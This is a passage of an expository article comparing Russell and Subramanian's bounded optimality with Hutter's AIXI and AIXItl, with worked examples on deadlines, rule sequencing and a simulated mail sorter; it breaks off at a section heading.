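# Bounded optimality and AIXItl: two definitions of the best agent under limited computation

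## Agents that need time to think

Bounded optimality and AIXItl are two definitions, from the theory of artificial intelligence, of the best agent possible with limited computation. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. Economists and philosophers have long described the ideal agent as one that always picks the action with the best expected outcome. Their description leaves out the time any real machine needs to find that action.

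Tournament chess makes the omission easy to see. Each player has a fixed amount of time to think and loses if it runs out, however strong their position. Suppose a program searches every possible continuation to the end of the game before it moves. Given enough time, it would find the best move. But it would have to search more positions than there are molecules in the universe, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* takes from the economist Herbert Simon. Because the search never checks the clock, the program would run out of time on its first move and lose.

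This program would eventually choose perfect moves, but it loses game after game because it spends too many minutes searching. Whether we judge it to be perfect depends on whether we count the search as an event that uses up time. When does a theory of the best agent count thinking as something that happens in the world?

### Percepts, actions and programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, defines terms that make the question precise. At each time step, the environment is in some state, and the agent receives a percept and emits an action. The percept is the part of the state that the agent's sensors detect. The state and the action determine the next state. In the chess case, the state includes the position, both clocks and the opponent's plans. The percept covers only the board and the clocks, and the action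 is a move or no move.

A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of states, such as one point for a won game and half a point for a draw. It is part of the designer's problem rather than part of the agent, which need not represent it. An environment and a utility function together make up a task environment.

A designer who does not know which environment an agent will meet can calculate the agent's expected utility by multiplying the utility in each possible environment by that environment's probability and adding the results. For example, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero, so somebody who cares only about the money will prefer the even chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern justification for maximising expected utility in 1944,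 when they proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

An agent function is the abstract mapping from everything perceived so far to the action taken at each moment. An agent program is code that produces an agent function when it runs on a particular machine. The machine executes only a finite number of instructions per time step. If the program has not chosen an action by the end of a step, the machine emits a null action, which is also part of the agent function. When the program does choose an action, it may be responding to a percept that arrived much earlier.

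This distinction explains why the exhaustive chess program fails. "In each position, play the best move" describes one agent function, but the program, run on a real computer, produces another, which consists of null actions until its time runs out and beyond. The best move is computable, meaning that some program eventually returns it. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on a given machine if some program for that machine produces each action on time. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable, and in most interesting environments the ideal agent function is not feasible.

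### Four standards of rationality

Under the classical standard of perfect rationality, an agent acts at every instant to maximise expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. It need not know everything, but it must work out the consequences of what it knows instantly. In chess, such an agent would earn the highest expected score against its opponents, and no program can play that way. In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview about his career, Russell (2017) treats chess as the easy case because the board is tiny and fully visible and the rules are known, yet maximising utility is still out of reach.

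An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches exhaustively meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10^50 times too long. They held that artificial intelligence researchers had in practice taken calculative rationality as their theoretical goal, and that system-builders had then resorted to trial and error to reach a usable speed.

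An agent with metalevel rationality optimises its computations rather than its actions. A chess program built this way chooses each step of its search, looking for the sequence of steps that leads to the best move within the time limit. Human players do a rough version of this without effort. As Russell remarks, nobody spends long working out how to win after a blunder that the opponent is not going to make. Approximations have worked well in real programs, but the full standard is hard to meet because choosing the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

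Russell and Subramanian defend bounded optimality, a standard that applies to programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other program on the same machine. They imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Only a tiny share of these play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which program that is, but it certainly exists, while a perfectly rational chess program may not.

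### The price of deciding

In 1952, before any of these definitions, the statistician I. J. Good observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have reason to use them sparingly. In 1971 Good separated "type I" rationality, which is perfect rationality, from "type II", which maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Simon argued from the 1940s onwards that economists should study people with limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation, and coined the phrase "bounded rationality" for this programme. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means examining the options one at a time and taking the first that meets a preset level of aspiration. Russell and Subramanian credit both men but object that Simon's work never grew into a general account of how a bounded agent should be built, and that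 Good's version considers only one decision at a time. They argue that this gives a type II agent no reason to settle for less than the best possible deliberation, even when finding it takes more effort than it is worth.

The term "bounded optimality" appears in a 1987 paper on medical decision systems by Eric Horvitz. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, describes a patient in intensive care whose breathing is getting worse. A computer has to estimate the probability of some condition before it starts a costly treatment. Its estimate becomes more precise the longer it runs, and a more precise estimate is worth more. Meanwhile the patient is gasping. Horvitz represents the cost of delay by a factor D(t), obtained from an expert physician, which falls from one towards zero as time passes. The net value of acting at time t is then

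net value(t) = value of the estimate at t × D(t)

In the example, the product rises to a maximum and then falls. The system should stop computing at the maximum, even though more computation would still improve the estimate. If the patient suddenly deteriorates, D(t) drops more steeply, and a cruder method that improves quickly at the start becomes better than the method that would have been best if the patient had stayed stable. The curves are sketches of an imagined case rather than measurements, but they illustrate that the best way to compute depends on how the situation changes during the computation.

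Horvitz calls a system bounded-optimal when it selects the available inference strategy with the highest net value. Selecting a strategy also takes time, and Horvitz acknowledges in a footnote that without some limit on this effort, set by experience or rule of thumb, there is a "problem with infinite analytical regress".

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description of the problem, D0, the options are sums of money. But the saver could first deliberate in several ways, so a fuller description, D1, adds those ways to the options. Choosing how to deliberate may also take thought, which gives D2, and the reason for moving from D0 to D1 applies again at every later stage. A chess player faces the same problem on a single clock, since time spent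 deciding which lines to search leaves less time to search them.

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the theory of subjective probability, strictly applied, requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

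Some economists have tried to resolve the regress by taking it to its limit. As Thorstad reports, Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the series of ever richer problems converges, typically after uncountably many steps, to a single problem that contains all the options at once. Philippe Mongin later found, in a related setting, that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation returns the same action whatever the state of the world, which makes the deliberation pointless. Thorstad doubts that these constructions describe any real agent's situation, because each richer problem is much harder to solve than the last, while the gain from solving it soon shrinks. His doubt seems right, since a theory for agents who are short of time should not start by giving them infinitely many problems.

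Bounded optimality avoids the stack by optimising the program as a whole. A program may include any amount of reasoning about its own reasoning, but all of it runs on the same machine and against the same clock, so the agent does not have to justify its choice of method at a further level. Russell concludes that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration would do best on average over the decisions the system will face. A designer chooses that configuration, and the definition does not count the designer's work against the agent.

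### Whether the environment waits

The effect of an agent's thinking time depends on what the environment does while the agent thinks. Under a turn-taking protocol, the environment waits. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) models the agent and environment as two machines that write to each other in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept before the next cycle begins. The cycle number counts exchanges rather than seconds, so an agent can take a millisecond or a century to choose its fifth action and still be in cycle five. Each machine does its intermediate calculations on a work tape that the other cannot read.

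In Russell and Subramanian's model, the agent and the environment share a clock. At every tick, the agent emits an action, possibly a null one, and the environment moves to its next state. A null action counts like any other, and the environment responds to it.

Chess can be modelled with only the pieces, as a turn-taking game, or with the clocks as well, as a game with a shared clock. The position doesn't change while a player thinks, but the player's clock keeps running, so slowness can harm an agent only if the model includes the clocks.

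### AIXI

Hutter starts from the opposite end to Russell and Subramanian, by supposing that computing power is unlimited. Playing perfect chess would then be trivial, as Hutter notes, but driving a car would not, because nobody can write down exactly what problem the driver has to solve. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for the best agent when all it knows at the start is that some computable rule governs its environment. The agent and the environment take turns, and every percept the agent receives includes a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed lifetime.

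AIXI treats computer programs as hypotheses about its environment. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output. AIXI discards q if this output disagrees with what AIXI has perceived. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−length(q)), with the length measured in bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit.

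The weights add up to the universal mixture, written ξ, which serves as AIXI's prior belief:

ξ(percepts, given actions) = the sum of 2^(−length(q)) over every program q that turns those actions into those percepts

The construction goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who used it for pure prediction and proved that its forecasts converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable. Hutter's step was to let the predictor act. In each cycle AIXI considers every way p of behaving from then on and computes

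value(p) = the sum, over the surviving programs q, of 2^(−length(q)) × the future reward that p would collect from q

AIXI then takes the first action of the best p. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and there is one cycle left. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the shorter environment and 0 in the longer. Action B gives 0 in the shorter and 3 in the longer. A scores 4/4,096 and B scores 3/4,096, so AIXI takes A. If B's reward were 5 instead of 3, AIXI would take B, even though B is rewarded only in the less likely environment.

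No computer can evaluate AIXI's formula. It sums over infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can identify all of these in advance. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a definition more than an algorithm. Its actions are only "limit-computable", meaning that a machine could keep improving its approximation and eventually settle on the right action, but nothing would show when it had done so. The formula also has no term for the computation needed to evaluate it.

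Russell and Subramanian define the best agent under limited computation as the program that performs best on a given machine while the environment keeps changing. Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that chooses, in every cycle, among programs limited to length ℓ and computing time t. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model, called space-time embedding, the agent is part of the environment, which stores, alters and computes it.

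## The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with a machine that sorts post. A camera photographs the address on a letter, a program reads the postcode, and the machine drops the letter into a bin. If the next letter arrives before the program has finished, the two letters jam. A program that reads every address correctly but too slowly will sort nothing, so it should get a low score. Under the definitions below it does, without a separate penalty for computation time.

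### Where delay enters the score

An environment E has a set of possible states, a starting state and two functions: a transition function f_e, which produces the next state, and a percept function f_p, which produces the percept. If X(t) is the state at time step t, O(t) the percept and A(t) the action, then

X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = f_p(X(t))

These equations run the world forward one step at a time, as long as something supplies the actions. An agent function f supplies them from the percepts received so far:

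A(t) = f(O(0), O(1), …, O(t))

Together, f and E determine the whole history of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as effects(f, E). They assume a deterministic environment with discrete steps to keep the notation short, and say that none of their results depends significantly on these assumptions.

In a physical agent, the actions come from a program p running on an architecture M. The architecture is an interpreter. At each step it takes the program, the program's internal state I(t) and the current percept, runs the program for one step, and returns a new internal state and an action:

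M(p, I(t), O(t)) = (I(t+1), A(t))

The internal state holds all the data the program keeps between steps, including unfinished calculations. If p needs more instructions than M can execute in one step, the unfinished work carries over into I(t+1), and A(t) is a null action or a repeat of the previous one, depending on how the programmer wrote p.

The program and the machine together determine an agent function, Agent(p, M). To construct it, Russell and Subramanian start p in its initial internal state, let M and the environment advance together, and record the action that M emits after each sequence of percepts. Each action depends only on the internal state and the current percept, so the agent cannot respond to anything that has not happened yet. If L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, the feasible functions are

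Feasible(M) = every f such that f = Agent(p, M) for some p in L_M

The value of a program is the utility U of the history that it brings about on its machine:

V(p, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(p, M), E))

For a set **E** of possible environments, V(p, M, **E**) is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each environment.

Suppose that a time step lasts one second, that one letter arrives at step 0 and the next at step 3, and that p needs four steps on M to read a postcode. M emits null actions at steps 0, 1 and 2. Each time, f_e takes the null action and returns a state in which the next letter is a second closer. The state X(3) contains a jam. At step 3, p finishes and M emits the correct bin number, too late to prevent the jam. On a machine twice as fast, p finishes at step 1, and the letter is in its bin a second before the next one arrives.

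The same program reads the address correctly on both machines, but the machines turn the program into different agent functions, which lead to different histories, one with a sorted letter and one with a jam. Delay affects the program's value because f_e receives null actions while the program computes. In Horvitz's example of the patient in intensive care, a doctor had to supply a separate factor for the harm from waiting. In this framework, f_e would include the patient's worsening breathing, and the harm from waiting would follow from that.

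*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) reports an experiment in which the value of a program on a fixed machine, measured as the share of tasks passed, rose as the environment slowed down. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, attempted 100 real-time computer tasks while the experimenters ran the environment at different speeds and left the model's own computation unchanged. Set to reason at length, the model passed 9% of the tasks at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% when the environment paused until it acted. At normal speed, a setting with much less reasoning scored 8%, so the extra reasoning gained almost nothing because it used up the time in which the model could have acted on it.

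### Why the choice is among programs

In this notation, a perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = the f with the highest V(f, **E**), among all agent functions

A bounded-optimal agent on M runs the program

p_opt = the p with the highest V(p, M, **E**), among all programs in L_M

Only the second definition includes the machine. The first compares all functions, including those the machine cannot implement. Control engineers make the same idealisation when they treat a controller as responding instantly. This does little harm if the controller is much faster than the plant it controls. In chess or mail sorting, where the calculation takes about as much time as is available, it leaves out the main difficulty.

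A designer could instead look for the best deliberation before each action, as Good's type II rationality requires, but selecting that deliberation also takes computation. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved how hard the selection can be. In one case, an agent divides its thinking time among several problems, each with an algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs. Finding the best division is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Dividing effort among possible actions is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. When the agent must choose a limited number of computations or observations to work out what state the world is in, the problem is in general PSPACE-hard, which most computer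 scientists believe is harder still.

A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to solve these problems. It may choose its computations by a crude rule of thumb, as long as no other program on the same machine does better overall. Russell and Subramanian point out that the two standards coincide if the designer is preparing an agent for a single decision in a single situation. They differ when one program has to make many decisions, because it can then save computation on some to do better on the rest.

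The strongest argument for bounded optimality is that it sets a standard for programs, and so always picks out something that could run. A designer controls only the program, which generates both the agent's actions and its computations. A standard for actions or for deliberations can demand something that no program delivers, in which case every agent fails it. If somebody proves that a program is bounded-optimal for a given machine, running it on that machine will produce the best results the machine can achieve.

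Work in game theory and ethics has also turned from choosing individual actions to choosing the program or procedure that selects them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal in every round is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The theorem concerns a limit on memory rather than speed, but it also depends on choosing programs instead of individual moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position in ethics. He considered how a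 philosophy department should admit doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is always bounded-optimal. Several may tie, which is why Russell speaks of one program or a small equivalent class of them. A bounded-optimal program can still perform badly. For example, if a machine is too slow to read any postcode before the next letter arrives, its bounded-optimal program may be one that rejects every letter without reading it.

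The best program also depends on which environments the designer includes and how likely each one is. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for designing agents but notes that there is no obvious criterion for deciding which problems an agent should expect. A general-purpose agent has to divide its resources among tasks such as conversation, shopping and travel, so the best program for the whole mixture may not be the best for any single task. Das suggests that this could explain some apparent errors in human reasoning, because a better method for one kind of problem might use resources that the brain needs for others. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs an independent account of the problems that human brains evolved to handle, since almost any habit could look optimal for a conveniently chosen mixture of problems.

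### Three kinds of time pressure

To prove that a particular program is bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian restrict the environment and the machine. They consider episodic environments, in which the agent makes a series of separate decisions. Each episode ends when the agent takes a certain kind of action, such as dropping a letter into a bin. The environment then resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the total utility is the sum over the episodes. A program that does better on the average episode therefore does better overall.

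The agent has a stock of decision procedures, or rules. Each rule takes a known number of seconds to run and then recommends an action. Its quality is the expected reward from taking that action at the start of the episode. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order, giving each the same initial percept, until the sequence ends or a deadline arrives. It then takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

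With a fixed deadline, an action has the same utility at any moment up to a known time and no effect afterwards. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a property of the utility function rather than of the environment. They compare it with a starter's pistol, where the mistake is acting too early. Theorem 1 of their paper states that the best program under a fixed deadline is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. The agent acts on only one recommendation and knows in advance how long it has, so running another rule first cannot help and may make the best rule miss the deadline.

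A fixed time cost reduces the utility by a constant amount c for every second before the agent acts, as when somebody keeps a taxi waiting. This can hold only approximately, because utilities have a finite range and so can't fall at a constant rate forever. The agent's value is the quality of its best rule minus c times the total running time of the sequence. Theorem 2 states that the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting its own time cost. Suppose one rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes two seconds, another has a quality of 0.7 and takes seven seconds, and c is 0.05. The slower rule alone is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. Running the faster rule first would lower this to 0.25, because the agent would take nine seconds and still act on the slower rule's recommendation.

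With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only how probable each possible deadline is. A signal called a herald announces the deadline when it comes, and the agent meets the deadline if it responds at once. Many real deadlines have no herald. For example, a researcher who keeps improving a paper may find out too late that somebody else has published the result. Russell and Subramanian leave such cases aside, which makes their problem much easier, because an agent with a herald can keep computing until the last moment without the risk of acting too late.

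### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

The paper's small example has three rules. Rule r1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

If the program is r1 followed by r2, the agent has no recommendation for the first 2 seconds. From second 2 to second 7 it has the recommendation of r1, and from second 7 onwards it has that of r2. The deadline falls in the middle period with a probability of 0.5 and in the last with a probability of 0.3, so the value is

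0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The three rules can form 15 sequences without repetition, but only the seven that run the rules in order of increasing quality need checking. If a worse rule follows a better one, the agent will never act on the worse rule's recommendation, and removing that rule can only make later rules run sooner. The table gives the value of these seven sequences under the uncertain deadline and under fixed deadlines of 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

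| Program | Deadline at 4 s | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Deadline uniform over 0–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| r2, r3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The best single rule is r1 for a fixed deadline of 4 seconds, r2 for 6 and r3 for 8, as Theorem 1 requires. When the deadline is uncertain, r3 is a poor choice despite having the highest quality, because the deadline arrives before it finishes 70% of the time. Both r2 alone and r1 followed by r2 achieve the best value, 0.25. Adding r3 at the end doesn't change this value, because r3 would finish after the last possible deadline.

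The pair ties with r2 alone because running r1 first gains as much as it loses. The agent has something to act on between seconds 2 and 5, when r2 alone would leave it with nothing, which gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. But r2 now finishes at second 7 instead of second 5, and during those two seconds the agent has a recommendation worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, which loses 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If r1 took only one second, the pair would be worth 0.30 and would beat every single rule. A quick, mediocre answer is worth computing first when the gain from having it early exceeds the loss from delaying the better answer.

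An agent that learned the deadline at the start of each episode could choose the right rule every time, and its average value would be 0.37. An agent that doesn't know the deadline averages 0.12 less, even if it knows everything else about its environment, because its program must commit to an order of computation before the agent learns how long it has.

The best program also depends on the machine. On a machine twice as fast, the rules take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The value of r2 alone rises to 0.375, but r3 alone now reaches 0.455, and no sequence does better. So r3, a poor choice on the slower machine, is optimal on this one, even though the rules and the world are the same.

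### Computing the best sequence

Even after discarding sequences in which quality falls, a set of n rules leaves 2^n possibilities, too many to check when n is large. Russell and Subramanian find the best sequence by dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones.

They number the rules in increasing order of quality and fill in a table. The entry S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i finishing at time t. If rule k came just before rule i, then rule k must have finished at time t − t_i, where t_i is the running time of rule i. When rule i finishes, the quality of the agent's best recommendation rises from q_k to q_i. The improvement matters only if the deadline has not yet arrived, which has a probability of 1 − P(t), where P(t) is the probability of a deadline by time t. So

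S(i, t) = the maximum, over all earlier rules k, of S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × (1 − P(t))

Having no earlier rule counts as having one with zero quality and zero value. In the three-rule example, r1 finishes at second 2 and has a value of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If r2 follows and finishes at second 7, it adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09, which brings the total to 0.25 again.

The best value overall is the largest entry in the row for the highest-quality rule. Some optimal sequence always ends with that rule, because appending a better rule to a sequence never lowers its value. This depends on the herald, because if the deadline came without warning, an agent that started one more computation would risk losing the answer it already had.

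The table has one row for each of the n rules and one column for each time step up to L, the sum of all the running times. Each entry requires comparing at most n earlier rules, so the total work grows in proportion to n²L. For 40 rules with running times of 1 to 40 steps, L is 820 and the table needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons, whereas there are more than a trillion sequences of rising quality. If the running times have many digits, L can be enormous even when there are few rules, but rounding the times gives a good approximation with a reasonable amount of computation. Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the exact problem is hard in general. They report a result by John Binder that any algorithm that learns about the deadline only by querying P(t) at one time after another needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

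For some common distributions the factor L disappears. The work grows as n² if the deadline follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of interruption in the next second is always the same, or a uniform distribution that lasts longer than the total running time of all the rules. For a shorter uniform distribution, like the one in the three-rule example, the work grows as n³, because the best sequence may have to stop before it reaches the highest-quality rule.

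Later research has studied the closely related problem of scheduling contract algorithms. A contract algorithm, much like one of these rules, guarantees a correct result only if it gets its full prescribed time. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) studies how to schedule longer and longer runs of such an algorithm when information about the interruption may come as a probability distribution. The standard measure in that field is the largest possible ratio between the time that has passed and the length of the longest completed run. Bounded optimality uses an average instead of a worst case, so a bounded-optimal program may return no answer if the deadline comes early. In the three-rule example, r2 alone is optimal, yet it returns no answer in half of all episodes.

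### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation of the mail sorter. The real machine the example is based on used a single neural network on a chip to read postcodes. They asked how much a well-chosen sequence of networks could improve on the best single one.

The simulation had 40 networks, with running times spaced evenly from 1 to 40. A network that ran for time t read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for t = 1, 83% for t = 2 and 99% for t = 5. A letter in the correct bin scored 1 and a letter in the wrong bin scored 0. Rejecting a letter scored no worse than sending it to the wrong bin and took no time, so the sorter could reject by default whenever no network had finished. Because a signal announced each new letter, the sorter could always clear the old one in time and never jammed.

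They compared the bounded-optimal sequence, the best single network, and two programs that followed simple policies an engineer might adopt. The first of these two used the network whose running time equalled the average interval between letters, which they treated as finishing in 50% of cases. The second used a network that would finish in 90% of cases. All four programs rejected the letter if no network had finished.

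Both the bounded-optimal sequence and the best single network earned the most utility per second when letters arrived at about 6 a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more than the single network on the same hardware. Neither of the simple policies did well at every arrival rate. The 90% policy did badly when letters came less than about 3 seconds apart, because it had to use very fast and inaccurate networks, but it caught up with the best single network once the average interval exceeded 4 seconds. The 50% policy matched the best single network when letters came every 2 seconds or less, but fell far behind once the interval exceeded 5 seconds. At those longer intervals, it was still throwing away half its results even though extra running time hardly improved accuracy.

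When letters arrived quickly, running several short networks in sequence did better than running one longer network. The sequence also helped when letters arrived slowly, mainly by rejecting fewer of them, because a fast network had usually produced an answer before the slower one finished.

Another test kept the average interval at 20 seconds but changed how much the intervals varied. As arrivals became less regular, the sequence performed about as well as before, and its advantage over the best single network grew. The sequence has an answer ready when the interval is short and a better one when it is long, while choosing a single network means guessing how long the sorter will have. Russell and Subramanian infer that a bounded agent in an unpredictable world should probably have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

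The 7% was calculated from an assumed accuracy curve, without sorting any real letters, and it also depends on how the overall score weighs accuracy, rejections and speed. The qualitative result is more secure. A single rule is a sequence of length one, so the best sequence can never be worse than the best single rule, and only the size of the difference is an empirical question.

Similar designs have appeared in work on language models. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares agents that reason briefly and respond quickly with agents that plan at length while the environment changes. AgileThinker, an agent that does both, consistently outperformed agents that did only one as the tasks grew harder and the time pressure increased. The paper does not prove that AgileThinker is bounded-optimal, and a language model is much more complicated than a rule with a fixed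 quality and running time. Still, the advantage appeared under the conditions in which the theory predicts that an agent with a single speed of thought will do badly.

### Learning the rules

So far, the designer has known the quality of every rule. Russell and Subramanian also considered a designer who has to learn good rules and their qualities from examples. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm uses past episodes to produce one rule and an estimate of its quality. The dynamic programme then arranges the learned rules as if the estimates were correct.

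In agnostic learning, the learner looks for the best rule in a limited class, such as all networks up to a certain size, without assuming that the correct way to read a postcode has any particular form. For some classes, a moderate number of examples guarantees that the learned rule will, with high probability, be nearly as good as the best in the class.

Theorem 7 turns these guarantees into one for the whole agent. Suppose that each learned rule falls short of the best rule with the same running time by at most ε, except with probability δ. Suppose also that each estimate of quality is wrong by at most ε_q, except with probability δ_q. If the bounded-optimal program contains m rules, then the program p built from the learned ones satisfies

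V(p_opt, M, **E**) − V(p, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

with a probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q).

The proof replaces each rule in the optimal sequence with the learned rule of the same running time. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, so this substitution lowers the value by at most ε. The designer might not choose the resulting sequence, because the estimates might make another look better. The estimated value of each sequence can be off by up to ε_q in either direction, so a mistaken choice lowers the value by at most a further 2ε_q. If ε is 0.02, ε_q is 0.01, both failure probabilities are 0.01 and the optimal program has three rules, then the learned program is within 0.04 of the optimum with a probability of more than 94%.

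The theorem covers learning that happens outside the agent. The learner studies its examples on any computer the designer chooses before the sorter goes into service, so no letters pile up while it learns. The theorem also assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known, although Russell and Subramanian expected that further work could extend it to cases where the designer also estimates these.

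If the learner ran on M, it would become part of p. Its computations would take time and memory away from reading postcodes, and every second it spent on an old letter would delay a new one. In principle, the definition of bounded optimality still applies, because a program that learns is a member of L_M and has a value like any other. Das gives an example that shows how little this settles in practice. An agent called Mary sees 100 cases one after another, predicts a yes-or-no outcome for each, and scores a point whenever she is right. It would take far too much computation for her to follow the textbook method, which is to start with a probability for every hypothesis and revise them all after each case. She could use any of several learning methods that need less computation, but none is clearly the best across different domains. Das concludes that there is no definite answer to how Mary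 should play, even when her computing resources are fully specified. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition there is an answer, but only after somebody has specified the probability of every problem she might face.

An agent that learns also undermines the assumption that episodes come from a fixed distribution, because what it learns can affect which situations it meets next. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent with too small a program would never reach a stable optimal configuration. It would have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as its current program became obsolete.

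## A weaker target: optimal up to a faster machine

In the three-rule example, no program beats r2 on the original machine, but r3 does on a machine more than 20% faster. A program can also fail to be bounded-optimal because of a much smaller improvement. Multiplying a number by 2 gives the same result as shifting its binary digits one place to the left, but the shift may be slightly quicker. If it is, and an earlier answer is worth even a little more, a program that multiplies isn't bounded-optimal, because the same program with a shift is better. A proof that a program is bounded-optimal has to rule out every such improvement. The proofs for the mail sorter could do so only because they were limited to fixed sequences of rules with known running times.

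Russell and Subramanian suspected that the strict definition was too strong to allow many general results, so they took a looser one from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Complexity theorists compare algorithms by how running time grows with input size, and ignore constant factors. They would count sorting n items in time proportional to n log n instead of n² as an advance, but not replacing a multiplication with a shift. Ignoring constant factors lets them prove results that hold on many different computers, and analyse algorithms that use other algorithms as subroutines.

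Let T_max(p, n) be the longest time that algorithm p takes on any input of size n. Then p is classically optimal if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival p′ and every n greater than n0,

T_max(p, n) ≤ k × T_max(p′, n)

An algorithm that sorts n items in 3n log n steps takes three times as many steps as one that needs n log n, however large n is. For an algorithm that needs n² steps, the ratio grows without limit. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 100 for a thousand items and more than 50,000 for a million.

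### The worst case and the average case

Asymptotic bounded optimality, or ABO, applies the same slack to the value of an agent program. Let V_min(p, M, n, **E**) be the lowest value that p achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The measure of complexity is left to the designer, who might use the number of digits in a postcode. Let kM be a version of M that is k times faster. A program p is worst-case ABO on M if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival p′ and every n greater than n0,

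V_min(p, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V_min(p′, M, n, **E**)

The program p runs on the faster machine, while its rival p′ runs on M. The definition fixes the constants k and n0 before the rival is chosen, so a single speed-up has to be enough against all rivals, including a program that looks up stored answers for one level of complexity and fails at every other. The condition n > n0 means that p doesn't have to do well in simple environments. Because V_min is a minimum, the definition compares p in its worst environment with p′ in its own worst environment, which may be different. Russell and Subramanian describe an ABO program as "basically along the right lines". A parallel definition gives p a machine with k times the memory instead of k times the speed.

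The average-case definition uses the expected value over all the environments. A program p is average-case ABO on M if there is a constant k such that, for every rival p′,

V(p, kM, **E**) ≥ V(p′, M, **E**)

It needs no n, because the probabilities already determine how much each environment counts. The only comparison needed is with p_opt, the bounded-optimal program on M.

In the three-rule example, with a deadline equally likely at any moment within 10 seconds, p_opt is worth 0.25. Running r3 alone is worth 0.21 on M, but about 0.255 on a machine 10% faster, so r3 is ABO with k = 1.1. Running r1 alone is not ABO for any k, because its recommendation has a quality of only 0.2, however early it arrives. Russell and Subramanian state their theorems for the worst case and report that almost identical results hold for the average case.

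### Why the machine speeds up

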